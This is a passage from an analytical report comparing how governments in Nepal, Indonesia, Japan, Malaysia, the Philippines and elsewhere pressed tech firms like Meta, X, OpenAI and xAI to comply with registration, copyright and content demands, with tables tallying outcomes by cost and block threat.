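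X then refused to register. On 8 September Gurung said the company's letter gave corruption and a lack of transparency in Nepal as its reasons, according to Khabarhub's *X tells govt it will not register in a corrupt country*. The prime minister, KP Sharma Oli, had the letter read out in cabinet, according to *Letter of 'X' to Nepal* (न्यौपाने, 2025). Few companies in these cases have given a regulator so blunt a reason, but it is unconvincing because Twitter, as X then was, had registered in Indonesia, which scored only slightly better than Nepal on Transparency International's 2024 corruption index (37 out of 100 against 34).

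Young Nepalis protested in Kathmandu the same day against the ban and corruption, and 19 people died. The cabinet lifted the ban that night, and Gurung said the government had "no regrets" and that protesters had used the ban as a pretext (Dinesh, 2025, *Social media ban lifted in Nepal, registration case 'closed'*). Oli resigned on 9 September as crowds burned government buildings, including parliament. In all, 76 people died in the protests and riots (Himal Press, 2026, *Govt decides to withdraw social media regulation bill*).

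The ban helped bring down the government, but it was not the only cause. Protesters were already angry about the privileges of politicians' families, and Thapa calls the ban the final spark in a long-simmering fire. The ban added a grievance that half the country shared overnight.

### Was Nepal too small?

| | Indonesia, 2022 | Nepal, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Social media users | About 191 million | About 14.3 million |
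| Revenue at stake | Online media market of about $6.4 billion a year, including local firms | About $21 million a year for 18 foreign companies |
| Takedown deadline | As little as 4 hours | 24 hours |
| Registered before the blocks | Google, Facebook, Twitter, Apple, Netflix | TikTok, Viber and three small apps |
| Blocked | Eight services, mostly games | 26 platforms, including nearly all the largest |
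| How access returned | Steam and Yahoo registered, after about three days | The government gave up after five days |

The Nepali user figure comes from Digital Watch's *Techno(demo)cracy in action*, which puts it at 48 per cent of the population. Nepal's tax records give an unusually direct measure of foreign technology companies' revenue there. Republica's *Facebook, TikTok, Google and others pay Rs 410M in taxes to Nepal* reports that 18 foreign companies, including Meta, Google, Microsoft and Netflix, earned 2.76 billion rupees in the country in the 2023–24 financial year. The highest earner, which Republica does not name, paid 171 million rupees in value added tax. At Nepal's rate of 13 per cent, that implies sales of about 1.3 billion rupees (171 million ÷ 0.13), or 10 million dollars. The records may miss advertising that Nepali businesses buy through agencies abroad.

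Indonesia's figure is rougher. It is an estimate by Google, the investor Temasek and the consultancy Bain of spending on advertising, games, video and music. Even if the foreign platforms received only a tenth of it, they would have earned about thirty times as much as the 18 companies did in Nepal.

The market-access term in the inequality is therefore much larger for Indonesia than for Nepal. If refusing to register adds a 10 per cent chance of a year-long block, a company that earns 10 million dollars a year in Nepal would expect to lose 1 million, while one that earns 500 million in Indonesia would expect to lose 50 million. Paying people to judge Nepali-language complaints within 24 hours, and lawyers to defend the company in Kathmandu, could easily cost 1 million a year.

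Market size does not fully explain which firms registered. TikTok and Viber registered in Nepal, a small market that Meta and X thought they could do without. TikTok had already been blocked there for nine months, which suggests that the block persuaded it. Steam and PayPal let the deadline pass in Indonesia, one of the world's largest markets, though Steam registered within days of being blocked.

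### The demand and the timing

The content of the demands does little to explain why Nepal got less compliance than Indonesia, because Indonesia demanded more. The same trade group objected to both rules on similar grounds. Meta could hardly have refused Nepal on principle after registering in Indonesia, unless it worried that many other countries would make similar demands. There are many more countries of Nepal's size than of Indonesia's, and the cost would add up if dozens of them demanded a local contact and a grievance officer.

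By January 2025, 20 foreign firms, including Google, Apple and Microsoft, had registered with Nepal's tax authority, Thapa reports, and Dinesh notes that Meta and X had too. Registering for tax costs a company money, but it doesn't give the government anyone to summon over a post. This suggests the companies were resisting government control over content more than the expense.

Nepal let two deadlines pass in the spring of 2025, so Meta had good reason to expect that it would let the next one pass too. Indonesia had also postponed its deadline, but it had a longer record of blocking, including Telegram's web service in 2017 and TikTok in 2018. In 2022 it acted within days of its final warning.

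The order in which companies registered probably mattered even more. In Indonesia, Google and Facebook registered first, so the ministry only had to block services that far fewer people used every day. Each company that registered made it easier for the state to punish the rest. In Nepal the largest platforms all refused to register, and by August 2025 the government had to choose between blocking almost everything and backing down again. Nobody knows whether the Indonesian ministry would have cut off WhatsApp and YouTube for well over a hundred million people if Meta and Google had refused too.

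### What blocking costs the state

The platforms lost very little revenue from Nepal's ban. Even if it had completely shut out all 18 companies in the tax records, five days would have cost them about 290,000 dollars (21 million × 5 ÷ 365), less than Meta earned worldwide in an average minute of 2024.

Nepalis lost much more. Asia News Network's *Nepal’s social media ban explained in six questions* reports that Facebook had just started paying creators there, and the block stopped those earnings. It also reports that Ncell, a mobile operator, lost nearly 600 million rupees in monthly revenue during the earlier TikTok ban. That figure looks high, and other causes may have contributed, but if it is right, one Nepali company lost more in five months than all 18 foreign companies earned in Nepal in a year.

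Software exporters told Baral (2025, *Nepal's social media restrictions raise concerns over digital freedom and investment climate*) that foreign clients were becoming hesitant to work with them. Many government websites let people log in through Facebook or X, so the ban also cut citizens off from some government services. A former central bank official warned that the ban could deter investors and hurt Nepal's credit rating just as the country was due to lose access to cheap loans for the poorest countries. The United States, home to most of the blocked platforms, buys about 18.3 billion rupees of Nepali goods a year, according to Khabarhub, which is more than six times what the 18 companies earned in Nepal. Some former diplomats thought regulating the platforms would not harm this trade.

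Much of the harm from a block also falls on users who did nothing wrong, and they know the government imposed it. Many Nepalis work abroad and call home on WhatsApp or Messenger. Some users got round the block with VPNs, and one provider's sign-ups rose by more than 8,000 per cent, according to TechRadar's *Nepal is the 8th country in 2025 to issue a social media ban* (2025). VPNs reduce the harm to users, but also the pressure on the companies, which keep those users.

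A company threatened with a block will consider how long it could last as well as how likely it is. If public anger would end any block within a week, even a certain block would cost a company that earns 10 million dollars a year in Nepal only about 190,000 dollars (10 million ÷ 52). Registration might cost far more, so the company would refuse. A government that knows this has little reason to impose a block. Steam presumably registered in Indonesia within days because it expected the government there to keep its block in place.

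Some governments do keep blocks in place for months or years. Uganda blocked Facebook for most of five years, Nigeria blocked Twitter for 222 days, and Nepal banned TikTok for nine months without an uprising. Each block affected a single company, and users could move to another platform. Uganda's government also has less to fear from voters and protesters than Nepal's did. Indonesia's block on the chatbot Grok in January 2026 likewise affected only one service, which most people could do without.

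### Nepal after the ban

Meta and X got their users back without registering. The communications minister in the interim government of Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, promised not to ban social media, according to Khabarhub's *Minister Kharel assures social media will not be banned in Nepal*. The government also withdrew a bill, introduced under Oli, that would have let the state fine platforms up to 10 million rupees (about 70,000 dollars) and jail users for posts it judged harmful, according to The Kathmandu Post's *Government moves to withdraw Social Media Bill* (2026). Himal Press' *Upper house endorses proposal to withdraw Social Media Bill* (2026) reports that the upper house unanimously approved the withdrawal on 9 February 2026. Oli lost his seat in the general election the following month.

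Nepal is still trying to license foreign platforms. In June 2026 the ministry amended its broadcasting rules to require foreign and domestic streaming services to get permission, according to Republica's *Government brings OTT platforms under legal regulation*. A licence costs 10 million rupees. Dinesh (2026), in *Government regulates OTTs*, points out that the rules leave gaps over YouTube and Spotify and leave unregistered foreign services unregulated.

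## Sora 2 in Japan and Grok in Southeast Asia: requests to AI companies

In October 2025 Japan asked OpenAI to stop its video generator, Sora 2, from copying anime characters. Japan's AI law had no penalties at the time. Three months later Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines blocked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, because people were using it to make sexual images of real women and children. None of the three countries could have imposed a fine large enough to affect xAI.

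### Japan's AI Promotion Act

Japan's AI Promotion Act became law on 4 June 2025, and its main aim is to get the country to develop and use more AI. Most of the 28 articles in Japanese Law Translation's *Act on Promotion of Research and Development* (2025), the English text, deal with research, shared computing facilities, education and a new headquarters under the prime minister. Three articles matter to a company accused of causing harm:

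- Article 3 lists copyright infringement among the harms that misuse of AI can cause, and calls for transparency in how people develop and use it.
- Article 7 requires anyone who develops or provides AI products to cooperate with the government's measures.
- Article 16 tells the government to analyse cases in which misuse of AI infringes people's rights, and then to give guidance and advice or "take other necessary measures".

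The Act sets no penalty for a company that refuses to cooperate. According to heise online's *Japan admonishes OpenAI for copyright infringement in AI-generated anime videos*, the government could ask OpenAI to explain how Sora 2 works, how it filters prompts and how it handles deletion requests. Chambers and Partners' *AI Regulation in Japan* says the government may also publish the name of a company that breaks its obligations. Naming companies is the closest the Act comes to a sanction, but Article 16 does not mention it, so the power presumably rests on the phrase "other necessary measures".

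Japan could not easily threaten to block Sora either. In 2018 the government asked internet providers to block three websites that hosted pirated manga, but its plan to put such blocking into law failed when an expert panel could not agree.

### Altman's promise and the government's request

On 30 September 2025, OpenAI released Sora 2, a tool that turns a written prompt into a short video with sound, along with an app for sharing the videos. Users soon filled the app with characters from Pokémon, Dragon Ball, One Piece and Demon Slayer. OpenAI had chosen an opt-out policy, under which characters could appear without their owners' permission unless the owners objected.

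Akihisa Shiozaki, a lawyer and member of parliament for the governing party, tried Sora 2. He found that it refused to generate characters owned by American companies such as Disney, according to Neowin's *Stop ripping off manga and anime*. He suggested that the government use Article 16 if things did not improve.

Altman announced a change before the government made its request. In *Sora update #1* he promised rights holders "more granular control over generation of characters", similar to the opt-in model OpenAI already used for the likenesses of real people. He also promised to try sharing revenue with them, and praised Japan's creative output in particular. A press report reproduced by Currier (2025) dates the post to Friday 3 October. Jiji Press' *Japan Urges OpenAI to Address Copyright Issues* (2025) reports that the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy for the prime minister, made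 its request to OpenAI on Monday 6 October, and that Minoru Kiuchi, the minister for intellectual property strategy, disclosed it on 10 October.

The request therefore cannot have caused the promise, unless officials had already approached OpenAI privately, which nobody has reported. The Decoder's *Japan warns OpenAI over Sora 2* presents the post as a response to warnings from Japanese politicians and dates it to 4 October, which was the local date in Japan when it appeared. Altman's mention of Japan suggests, though, that he had noticed complaints from there.

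American rights holders probably worried OpenAI more. Cartoon Brew reports that Hollywood studios and talent agencies were telling clients to opt out, and that legal experts predicted lawsuits if the policy did not change. American law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each work that a company wilfully infringes, so an owner of 200 registered works could claim up to $30 million. Japanese publishers can claim such damages too, but generally only for works they registered in the United States before the infringement began. Sora blocked Disney characters but generated Japanese ones, which fits the idea that OpenAI was responding to whoever could most easily sue.

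### What OpenAI did

The Japanese government asked for more than Altman had offered. Digital minister Masaaki Taira said on television that the government wanted OpenAI to switch to an opt-in model, compensate owners when Sora used their characters, and let them request the deletion of videos. The Japan Times reports that, according to Taira, OpenAI had complied with the last of these requests. Complying required little of OpenAI, because American copyright law already gives platforms a strong reason to delete infringing material when its owner complains.

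OpenAI does not seem to have accepted the demand for prior permission at that stage. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Minister of State for Intellectual Property Strategy released statement on OpenAI's Sora2* (2025), Kiuchi said in his statement of 10 October that the company planned an opt-out system, more transparency about training data and stronger filters. This seems to conflict with Altman's promise of something like an opt-in, though Altman may have meant only that owners who came forward would get more settings to choose from.

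Japanese rights holders were still unhappy three weeks after the request. On 27 October CODA, an anti-piracy association of Japanese publishers, studios and other rights holders, wrote to OpenAI at its members' request. In *OpenAI 社に「Sora 2」の運用に関する要望書を提出* (2025), CODA said it had confirmed that Sora 2 was generating many videos identical or very similar to Japanese works, and attributed this to training on those works. It argued that Japanese law requires users of copyrighted work to get permission in advance, and that an owner's failure to object does not excuse them.

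CODA asked OpenAI not to train on its members' works without permission and to respond sincerely to their complaints. The first request would have required far more of OpenAI than the government had asked for, because filtering what users can make is easier than removing particular works from a trained model. CODA's legal position was also less clear on training than on opting out, since Japanese law generally allows copying for data analysis unless it would unreasonably harm the copyright owner. CODA argued that copying during training may itself be an infringement when a model reproduces specific works. OpenAI is not known to have agreed to the request on training.

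Disney fared better than Japanese publishers, who had a promise from Altman and their government's request to OpenAI. Disney had a filter that worked, and in December 2025 OpenAI announced an agreement that would let users create videos with Disney characters under licence.

OpenAI had commercial reasons to listen to the Japanese government. It had opened an office in Tokyo in 2024, and on 2 October 2025 it and the Digital Agency, which Taira led, announced that they would work together on AI for civil servants. A company with those interests would want to answer politely whether or not the law contained a penalty. This is a mild form of the market-access explanation, in which the state matters as a customer and does not need to block access to its market.

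The request's long-term effect cannot be observed because OpenAI discontinued Sora. The company announced the decision on 24 March 2026, saying it would focus its staff and computing power elsewhere, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) quotes a company statement that the Sora team would turn to simulating the physical world for robotics. *OpenAI Exits Video Generation* gives the closing dates as 26 April for the app and website, and 24 September for the interface that other companies used. None of these accounts suggests that Japan's complaint contributed to the decision.

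### What Grok was producing

Grok is available inside X, Musk's social network, and through its own app and website. In 2025 xAI gave it an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content. Around the end of that year, X users began asking Grok to alter photographs of real people to show them in bikinis, underwear or sexual poses. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that this produced tens of thousands of sexualised images of women and girls without their consent. Some showed children, according to *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026).

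Many governments reacted within the same few weeks, so the order of events matters here too.

| January 2026 | Southeast Asia | Elsewhere | X and xAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3–9 | Malaysia sends two notices; Indonesia opens an inquiry | Criticism spreads worldwide | Reply twice to Malaysia; limit image tools on X to paying users (9 January) |
| 10–11 | Indonesia, then Malaysia, blocks Grok | India says X has removed thousands of posts | |
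| 12–13 | Malaysia appoints lawyers to sue | Britain opens an investigation | |
| 14 | | California's governor calls for action; campaigners write to Apple and Google | Stop Grok's X account from editing real people into revealing clothing |
| 16 | The Philippines blocks Grok; Malaysia makes further demands | | |
| 21–23 | The Philippines, then Malaysia, restores access | | Give assurances to both governments |
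| 26 | | The European Union opens an investigation | |

Malaysia's communications regulator, the MCMC, first sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January, according to Newswav's *Govt implements temporary ban on AI Grok to protect vulnerable groups* (2026). In its replies, X relied mainly on users to report bad images. The regulator decided that this ignored the risks in Grok's design, Bernama reported, and ordered internet providers to block its app and website.

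Indonesia had become the first country to block Grok a day earlier. The Philippines followed on 16 January, and its telecoms regulator carried out the block within 24 hours of the government's request, according to Manila Bulletin's *CICC to lift access ban on Grok AI* (2026).

Trajano (2026), in *Grok*, argues that all three governments could act quickly because they had already restricted pornography, gambling and illegal sales online, and so had the legal and technical tools. Trajano rejects religious conservatism as an explanation for the blocks, since other conservative societies did not take similar action against Grok. The three governments also left X itself open, which limited the disruption to their own citizens and let them keep the much larger threat of blocking X for later.

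### What X and xAI promised

The Philippines was the first to restore access to Grok. On 21 January its cybercrime centre, the CICC, said xAI had pledged that Grok would "no longer use any content manipulation", according to Reuters' *Philippines to restore access to Grok after developer commits to safety fixes* (2026). The pledge seemed to have narrowed by the time the block ended. Daily Tribune's *Grok AI back online in Phl after safety fixes* (2026) reports that the communications department described tighter limits on prompts about real people and stronger enforcement of xAI's own policies, which is much less than removing the feature. A CICC official said the agency had checked the safeguards and was satisfied, but Newsbytes.PH's *DICT lifts ban on Grok after safeguards, compliance commitments* (2026) reports that the department based its conclusion on information from xAI. It also dates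 the end of the block to 21 January, two days before the Tribune's report.

Malaysia's regulator and communications ministry met X's representatives on 21 January and restored access to Grok two days later. The Star's *MCMC restores Grok access to users in Malaysia effective today (Jan 23)* (2026) reports that they had received explanations and "initial assurances". The minister, Fahmi Fadzil, went further that day and said that the assurances were confirmed and the problems had stopped, Malay Mail (2026) reported. He had previously told parliament that the regulator had received 17 complaints about Grok.

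Indonesia kept Grok blocked until 1 February. X wrote to the minister, Meutya Hafid, promising stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, tighter internal policies and procedures for responding to incidents, according to Antara's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions*. The ministry called the letter a basis for evaluation and said it would block Grok again if it found violations. Officials also pointed out that X, as a registered foreign platform, had to obey Indonesian law.

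The blocks lasted about 5 days in the Philippines, 12 in Malaysia and 22 in Indonesia. Getting the companies to engage was a gain for these governments, since xAI answered the Associated Press's questions that month with an automatic message reading "Legacy Media Lies". However, most of what X and xAI promised resembles what they had already announced worldwide on 14 January.

### Fines of a few thousand dollars

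Indonesia had fined X shortly before the Grok affair, which allows a comparison between a fine and a block. The ministry first imposed the fine on 20 September 2025 over pornographic content. X neither paid nor replied by the deadline, so the ministry sent a third warning on 8 October, according to VOI's *Komdigi Sends Third Warning Letter To X For Not Paying Administrative Fines* (2025). The ministry confirmed payment on 13 December, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs confirmed X Corp's compliance with fine* (2025).

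X had taken up to twelve weeks to pay a fine of about 4,800 dollars. Kuniawan (2025), in *X pays fine in Indonesia's first financial penalty over content moderation*, notes that it was the first fine the ministry had imposed on a social media company. AJI, Indonesia's independent journalists' union, criticizes the system behind the fine in *Kepmen Kominfo No. 522* (2025), arguing that the decree's takedown orders risk violating the constitutional right to communicate and obtain information.

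Malaysia had a larger fine, but it did not apply to X. Rahmat Lim & Partners' *Online safety in Malaysia* puts the maximum under the Online Safety Act 2025 at 10 million ringgit, about 2.5 million dollars. The Act covered only platforms with at least eight million Malaysian users, and X was exempt because it had reported fewer, according to Bernama's *Social Media Licence* (2026). The minister promised to review the threshold, but Mayer Brown's *Short Deadlines, Significant Penalties* (2026), published in July, still gives it as eight million.

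That left Malaysia with section 233 of its communications law, which makes it an offence to send obscene or grossly offensive material. Kumar and Ng (2026) explain in *S.233(1)(a) of the Communications and Multimedia Act 1998* that the offence is criminal, so any fine requires a conviction.

| Authority | Largest fine it could use | Who imposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Indonesia's communications ministry | Small sums that grow with each ignored warning; X's came to about $4,800 | The ministry |
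| Malaysia's MCMC | 500,000 ringgit (about $120,000) under section 233 | A court |
| The Philippines' cybercrime centre | 10 million pesos (about $170,000) for a company under the 2012 cybercrime law | A court |
| Britain's Ofcom | 10% of qualifying worldwide revenue | Ofcom |
| European Commission | 6% of worldwide turnover | The Commission |

The fines available in Southeast Asia clearly did not persuade X to negotiate. Indonesia's block produced a detailed written commitment from X within three weeks, which three warning letters in an earlier dispute had not. The comparison is fairly close because the company and the ministry were the same and both disputes concerned sexual content. But by then Grok was also in trouble in much larger markets.

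### Pressure from larger markets

X first restricted Grok before any country had blocked it. On 9 January it limited image generation on X to paying users, though anyone could still use the separate Grok app for free, according to Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026). Indonesia and Malaysia had opened inquiries by then, but so many others were complaining that the two governments' letters can explain only a little of X's decision.

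The second restriction, on 14 January, is harder to attribute. Bloomberg's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026) reports that it applied to all users, including paying ones. It came four days after Indonesia's block and two days after Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation that could lead to a large fine and a court order blocking X. Also on 14 January, California's governor urged the state's attorney general to hold xAI accountable, and 28 campaign groups wrote to the heads of Apple and Google asking them to remove Grok and X from their app stores, according to a report carried by LexisNexis. If the two companies had agreed, X could have lost new users in nearly every country at once.

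On rough numbers, the risk of a British fine seems to have mattered more to X than the blocks themselves. If X's qualifying revenue is 2.5 billion dollars a year, Ofcom could fine it up to 250 million dollars, and a 5 per cent chance of paying that maximum would cost X 12.5 million on average. If Grok earned 10 million dollars a year in the three Southeast Asian countries together, losing that revenue for 22 days would cost about 600,000 dollars (10 million × 22 ÷ 365).

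The blocks may still have influenced X indirectly by making a block elsewhere more likely. If X earns $250 million a year in Britain, and the example of Indonesia and Malaysia raised the chance of a year-long British block by one percentage point, the expected loss would be $2.5 million, about four times the direct loss. This indirect influence would also fit the precedent explanation, although other governments could copy an action here rather than a legal ruling.

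On 14 January X said it would also block Grok from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear wherever such content was illegal. The general wording suggests some concern for smaller states, since a company worried only about London and Brussels would have had less need for it. But Britain was planning new criminal offences that week, so the rule may have been aimed there too. The rule also limits what X conceded, because it protects people only in countries where the images are illegal.

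The Philippines' block cannot have caused either restriction, since it began two days after the second. The European Commission's Grok investigation also came too late, opening on 26 January (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). But X already knew the Commission was willing to punish it, because on 5 December 2025 the Commission had fined it €120 million over paid blue checkmarks and other breaches of transparency rules (Pingen, *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, 2025). That fine was almost 30,000 times what X paid Indonesia the same month.

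### Did the safeguards work?

Independent checks at least partly contradicted the companies' assurances. In *Elon Musk's Grok still being used to generate explicit images*, Desmarais (2026) reports that in a think tank's mid-January analysis, an overwhelming majority of the content users had made with Grok showed nudity or sexual activity. This is weak evidence of a broken promise, because Grok allowed adult content and a nude image might not show a real person.

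After X announced new curbs on Grok, nine Reuters reporters asked it to make sexualised images of people and warned it that the subjects had not consented. Grok still sometimes complied, according to Reuters' *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk's Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026), published on 3 February. Irish Examiner's *Grok still produces sexualized images*, a version of the same story, adds that Grok's public account on X was no longer producing the earlier flood of images. X seems to have restricted the public account more tightly than the private chatbot, as one would expect of a company trying mainly to end the bad publicity.

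The test does not show whether users in Jakarta, Kuala Lumpur or Manila could still make such images, because X had promised to block them where they were illegal. But it undermines the general assurance that users could no longer misuse Grok in this way. Eleven days before Reuters published its results, Malaysia's minister had said the problems were over, and the Philippines had relied largely on what xAI told it.

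Indonesian officials had said they would verify and test the steps X claimed to have taken, according to Republic World's *Indonesia Lets Elon Musk's Grok Back Online Under Tight Supervision* (2026). The ministry is not known to have published any results or to have blocked Grok again after the Reuters story. Malaysia's regulator said it would soon sue X and xAI, according to The Star's *MCMC to take legal action against X over explicit AI photos* (2026), but no outcome is known. Britain has been slower and may yet impose a far heavier penalty. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) was still marked as open on 14 October, more than eight months after the last of the three Southeast Asian governments let Grok back in.

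## What the cases show side by side

The cases so far contain 24 separate demands on technology firms. In the table, "yes" means the firm did most of what the authority asked, or promised to. The burden of complying, shown in brackets, is low when the demand called for paperwork, a small payment or something the firm largely did already, and high when it threatened a business, lasting revenue or the firm's position in other disputes.

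| Case | Demand (cost) | Largest fine | Could the state block or close the service? | Stronger body behind the regulator | Did the firm do it? | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Canada, 2009 | Limit apps' access to data (medium) | None | No | Federal Court | Yes: product change | Partly; a quiz app still took friends' data |
| Facebook, Canada, 2019 | Accept the Cambridge Analytica findings (high) | None | No | Federal Court | No | Still in court |
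| Google, Canada | Remove certain search results (low) | None | No | Federal Court | No | In court |
| Meta, Canada, 2026 | Help users recover accounts (low) | None | No | Federal Court | Yes: product change, promised | Due by June 2027 |
| Google, Uganda, 2025 | Register, document transfers (low) | $16 a day, from a court | Yes | Telecoms regulator | Yes: paper, promised | Unconfirmed |
| WhatsApp, Uganda, 2026 | Write assessments and notices (low) | $16 a day, from a court | Yes | Telecoms regulator | Yes: paper | Only the regulator has confirmed it |
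| WhatsApp, Brazil, 2021 | Keep accounts open (low) | None until August 2021 | Not over privacy | Prosecutors, two other agencies | Yes: product change | Prosecutors dispute it |
| WhatsApp, Brazil, 2021–22 | Rewrite policy, assess risks (medium) | About $9m from August 2021 | Not over privacy | Prosecutors, two other agencies | Partly: paper | Prosecutors sued |
| Meta, Brazil, 2024 | Stop AI training (high) | About $9m | No threat made | Prosecutors, competition authority | Yes: business change | Two months |
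| LinkedIn, Hong Kong, 2024 | Address concerns about AI training (low) | $6,400, from a court | No | None | Yes: business change | 388 days |
| LinkedIn, Hong Kong, 2025 | Not train by default (high) | $6,400, from a court | No | None | No | – |
| Platforms, Hong Kong, 2021–24 | Remove doxxing posts (low) | $6,400 and prison, from a court | No | Criminal courts | Yes: product change | Yes |
| Platforms, 12 authorities, 2023 | Resist scraping (low) | From under $300 to EU scale | No | Britain, Norway | Yes: largely did so already | Nobody measured it |
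| Worldcoin, Kenya, 2022–23 | Stop collecting data (high) | $35,000 | Not yet | None yet | No: paused for weeks, then launched | – |
| Worldcoin, Kenya, 2023–26 | Stop scanning, delete data (high) | $35,000 | Yes, by closing sites | Interior ministry, High Court | Yes: business change | Yes |
| Worldcoin, six other places, 2024–25 | Stop scanning or paying (high) | Mostly small | Yes, by closing sites | Police or ministries in some | Yes in three or four: business change | Mostly, at last report |
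| Meta, Nigeria, 2024 | Stop sharing WhatsApp data (high) | $220m | No threat made | None needed | No | Talks continue |
| Meta, Nigeria, 2025 | Get consent for targeted adverts (high) | $32.8m | No threat made | Consumer commission | No: paper promises | Regulator withdrew its orders |
| Twitter, Nigeria, 2021–22 | Open an office, among other things (medium) | None used | Yes, for 222 days | Whole government | No: promises | Office never opened |
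| Platforms, Indonesia, 2022 | Register, accept takedown rules (medium) | Negligible | Yes, eight services | None needed | Yes: paper | Yes |
| Platforms, Nepal, 2023–25 | Register, name local officers (medium) | $750 | Doubtful; block lasted five days | Cabinet | No, except TikTok, Viber and a few others | – |
| OpenAI, Japan, 2025 | Ask permission to use characters (medium) | None | No | None | Partly: product change | OpenAI closed Sora |
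| X and xAI, Southeast Asia, 2026 | Stop sexual images of real people (medium) | Under $200,000 | Yes, for 5 to 22 days | None needed | Partly: product change | Testers still got such images |
| X, Indonesia, 2025 | Pay a fine (low) | $4,800 | Yes | None needed | Yes, weeks late | Yes |

### Cheap demands and expensive ones

The next table counts the outcomes, first by the cost of the demand and then by whether the state could credibly threaten to block the service or close its sites.

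| | Demands | Met | Partly met | Not met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low cost | 9 | 8 | 0 | 1 |
| Medium cost | 7 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| High cost | 8 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| Credible block or closure | 8 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| No credible block or closure | 16 | 7 | 2 | 7 |

Firms complied with eight of the nine demands that cost little to meet, but only five of the other fifteen. They complied with six of the eight demands made where the state could block or close the service, and seven of the sixteen made elsewhere. The cost of complying therefore predicts the outcome better than the state's power to block or close the service does. The size of the fine predicts very little, since the two largest single fines, both Nigerian, led to no known change in what Meta does.

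The threat of being blocked matters more when a demand is expensive to meet. Of the fifteen demands of medium or high cost, firms met three of the five that came with a credible threat of a block or closure, and two of the ten that did not. Both exceptions are easy to explain, because Facebook could use one redesign everywhere in 2009 and Meta stopped training in Brazil for only two months.

The counts are small, and the cost grades are judgements made when the outcomes were already known. Moving LinkedIn's pause from low to medium cost changes the result only slightly, with firms complying with seven of eight low-cost demands and six of sixteen others. A worse problem is that regulators choose what to ask for, and weak ones may make low-cost demands because they expect to get nothing else. If Uganda's office had insisted that WhatsApp collect less data, the demand would have been expensive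 and WhatsApp would probably have fought it.

Cost is also compatible with all three explanations. When a demand costs little to meet, even a slight concern can be enough to make a firm comply, so those nine cases provide little evidence of which explanation applied.

### Where each explanation fits

Concern for reputation is consistent with WhatsApp's postponement of its policy in January 2021 and with X's first limits on Grok, which came before any country had blocked Grok. But the outcry was worldwide in both cases, and a weak regulator contributed little to it. The explanation fails for Worldcoin, which kept expanding after two long critical investigations, and for Facebook in 2019. It also fits poorly in Uganda, where Google gave in as the coverage faded. Bad press and legal risk arose together in the cases of LinkedIn's pause and OpenAI's promise to rights holders, so their effects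 can't be distinguished there.

The cases that best support market access as an explanation are Worldcoin's closure in Kenya, TikTok's registration in Nepal after a nine-month ban, and Steam's registration in Indonesia after a three-day block. LinkedIn and Facebook in 2009 changed their products with no threat of blocking. Meta and X let Nepal block them, and Twitter's promises to Nigeria lapsed once it was back online. The Uganda case doesn't show whether market access matters because the demands were so easy to meet, and the Grok case doesn't because Britain was investigating at the same time.

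Firms' wish to avoid setting precedents explains some refusals that cost alone does not, such as Google's refusal over search results in Canada. LinkedIn's insistence on training by default looks similar. Meta's settlement with Nigeria's data commission fits too, though fear of losing in court would have produced the same deal. But Google left the Ugandan ruling standing, and Worldcoin let one ruling after another go against its practice of paying for scans. The explanation is also hard to refute, because it predicts both settling and refusing, depending on what others might copy.

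### Meta's internal documents

Outsiders usually have to infer firms' real reasons. The best exception concerns scam advertising rather than privacy. Reuters obtained internal Meta documents dating from roughly 2021 to 2025, and its report appears in Interaksyon's *Meta created ‘playbook’ to fend off pressure to crack down on scammers* (2026). Several governments wanted Meta to check the identity of every advertiser. According to the documents, Meta could do this in any country in under six weeks, but doing it worldwide would cost about $2 billion, plus up to 4.8 per cent of revenue, or $7.9 billion on 2024 figures. Meta chose what staff called a "reactive only" stance, accepting full verification only where the law required it.

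In 2024 Taiwan's regulators told Meta that it would pay $180,000 for every unverified scam advert. Staff calculated that the fines would exceed Meta's total profits in Taiwan and that leaving would be cheaper than disobeying, and Meta rushed to comply. According to the documents, rule-breaking adverts made up 18 per cent of the Taiwanese business, or $342 million a year, which implies a total of about $1.9 billion. At $180,000 each, fines on about 10,600 adverts would have equalled that total. In 2025 Taiwan fined Meta only about $590,000, so the fines Meta expected mattered far more than those it paid. The threatened fines also grew with each offence, unlike a small flat fine.

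Hong Kong's financial regulators had no power to require verification, and Meta's cooperation with them was paper compliance. The company helped them draft a voluntary charter, and in July 2025 one of its lobbyists wrote that the final wording "does not introduce new commitments or require additional product development".

Before Japan had decided whether to legislate, Meta staff found out which keywords and celebrity names people there used when searching its public library of adverts, ran the same searches and deleted the scams that came up. This removed some fraud, and Japan did not impose the rule. Meta then wrote the tactic into a "general global playbook", which also advises offering voluntary checks a year before expected regulation and then asking for extensions.

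Meta's spokesperson, Andy Stone, denied that the company had tried to stall regulation and said deleting scam adverts from the library also removes them from the platforms. Lobbyists also have reason to exaggerate their successes to colleagues. Still, these documents are the closest thing available to a comparison of how one firm responds to the same demand in several places. Meta made the expensive change where the fine exceeded the value of the market, and cheaper ones where it feared only criticism or a future law. In Japan, Meta did worry about its reputation, but that worry led to a clean-up aimed at what officials would see. Staff also had some worry about precedent, noting that Google's decision to verify all its advertisers was changing what regulators expected.

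For *Understanding the Challenges Data Protection Regulators Face*, Popiel and Schwartz-Henderson (2022) held a roundtable with regulators from Africa and Latin America, then interviewed eight current or former regulators and campaigners. One Latin American interviewee described Google's usual answer to a ruling as "Your laws do not apply to me", and thought it was cheaper for the company to pay the fine than to change. Nobody seems to have published interviews with the platform staff who handled the cases in the table.

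### Ignored letters

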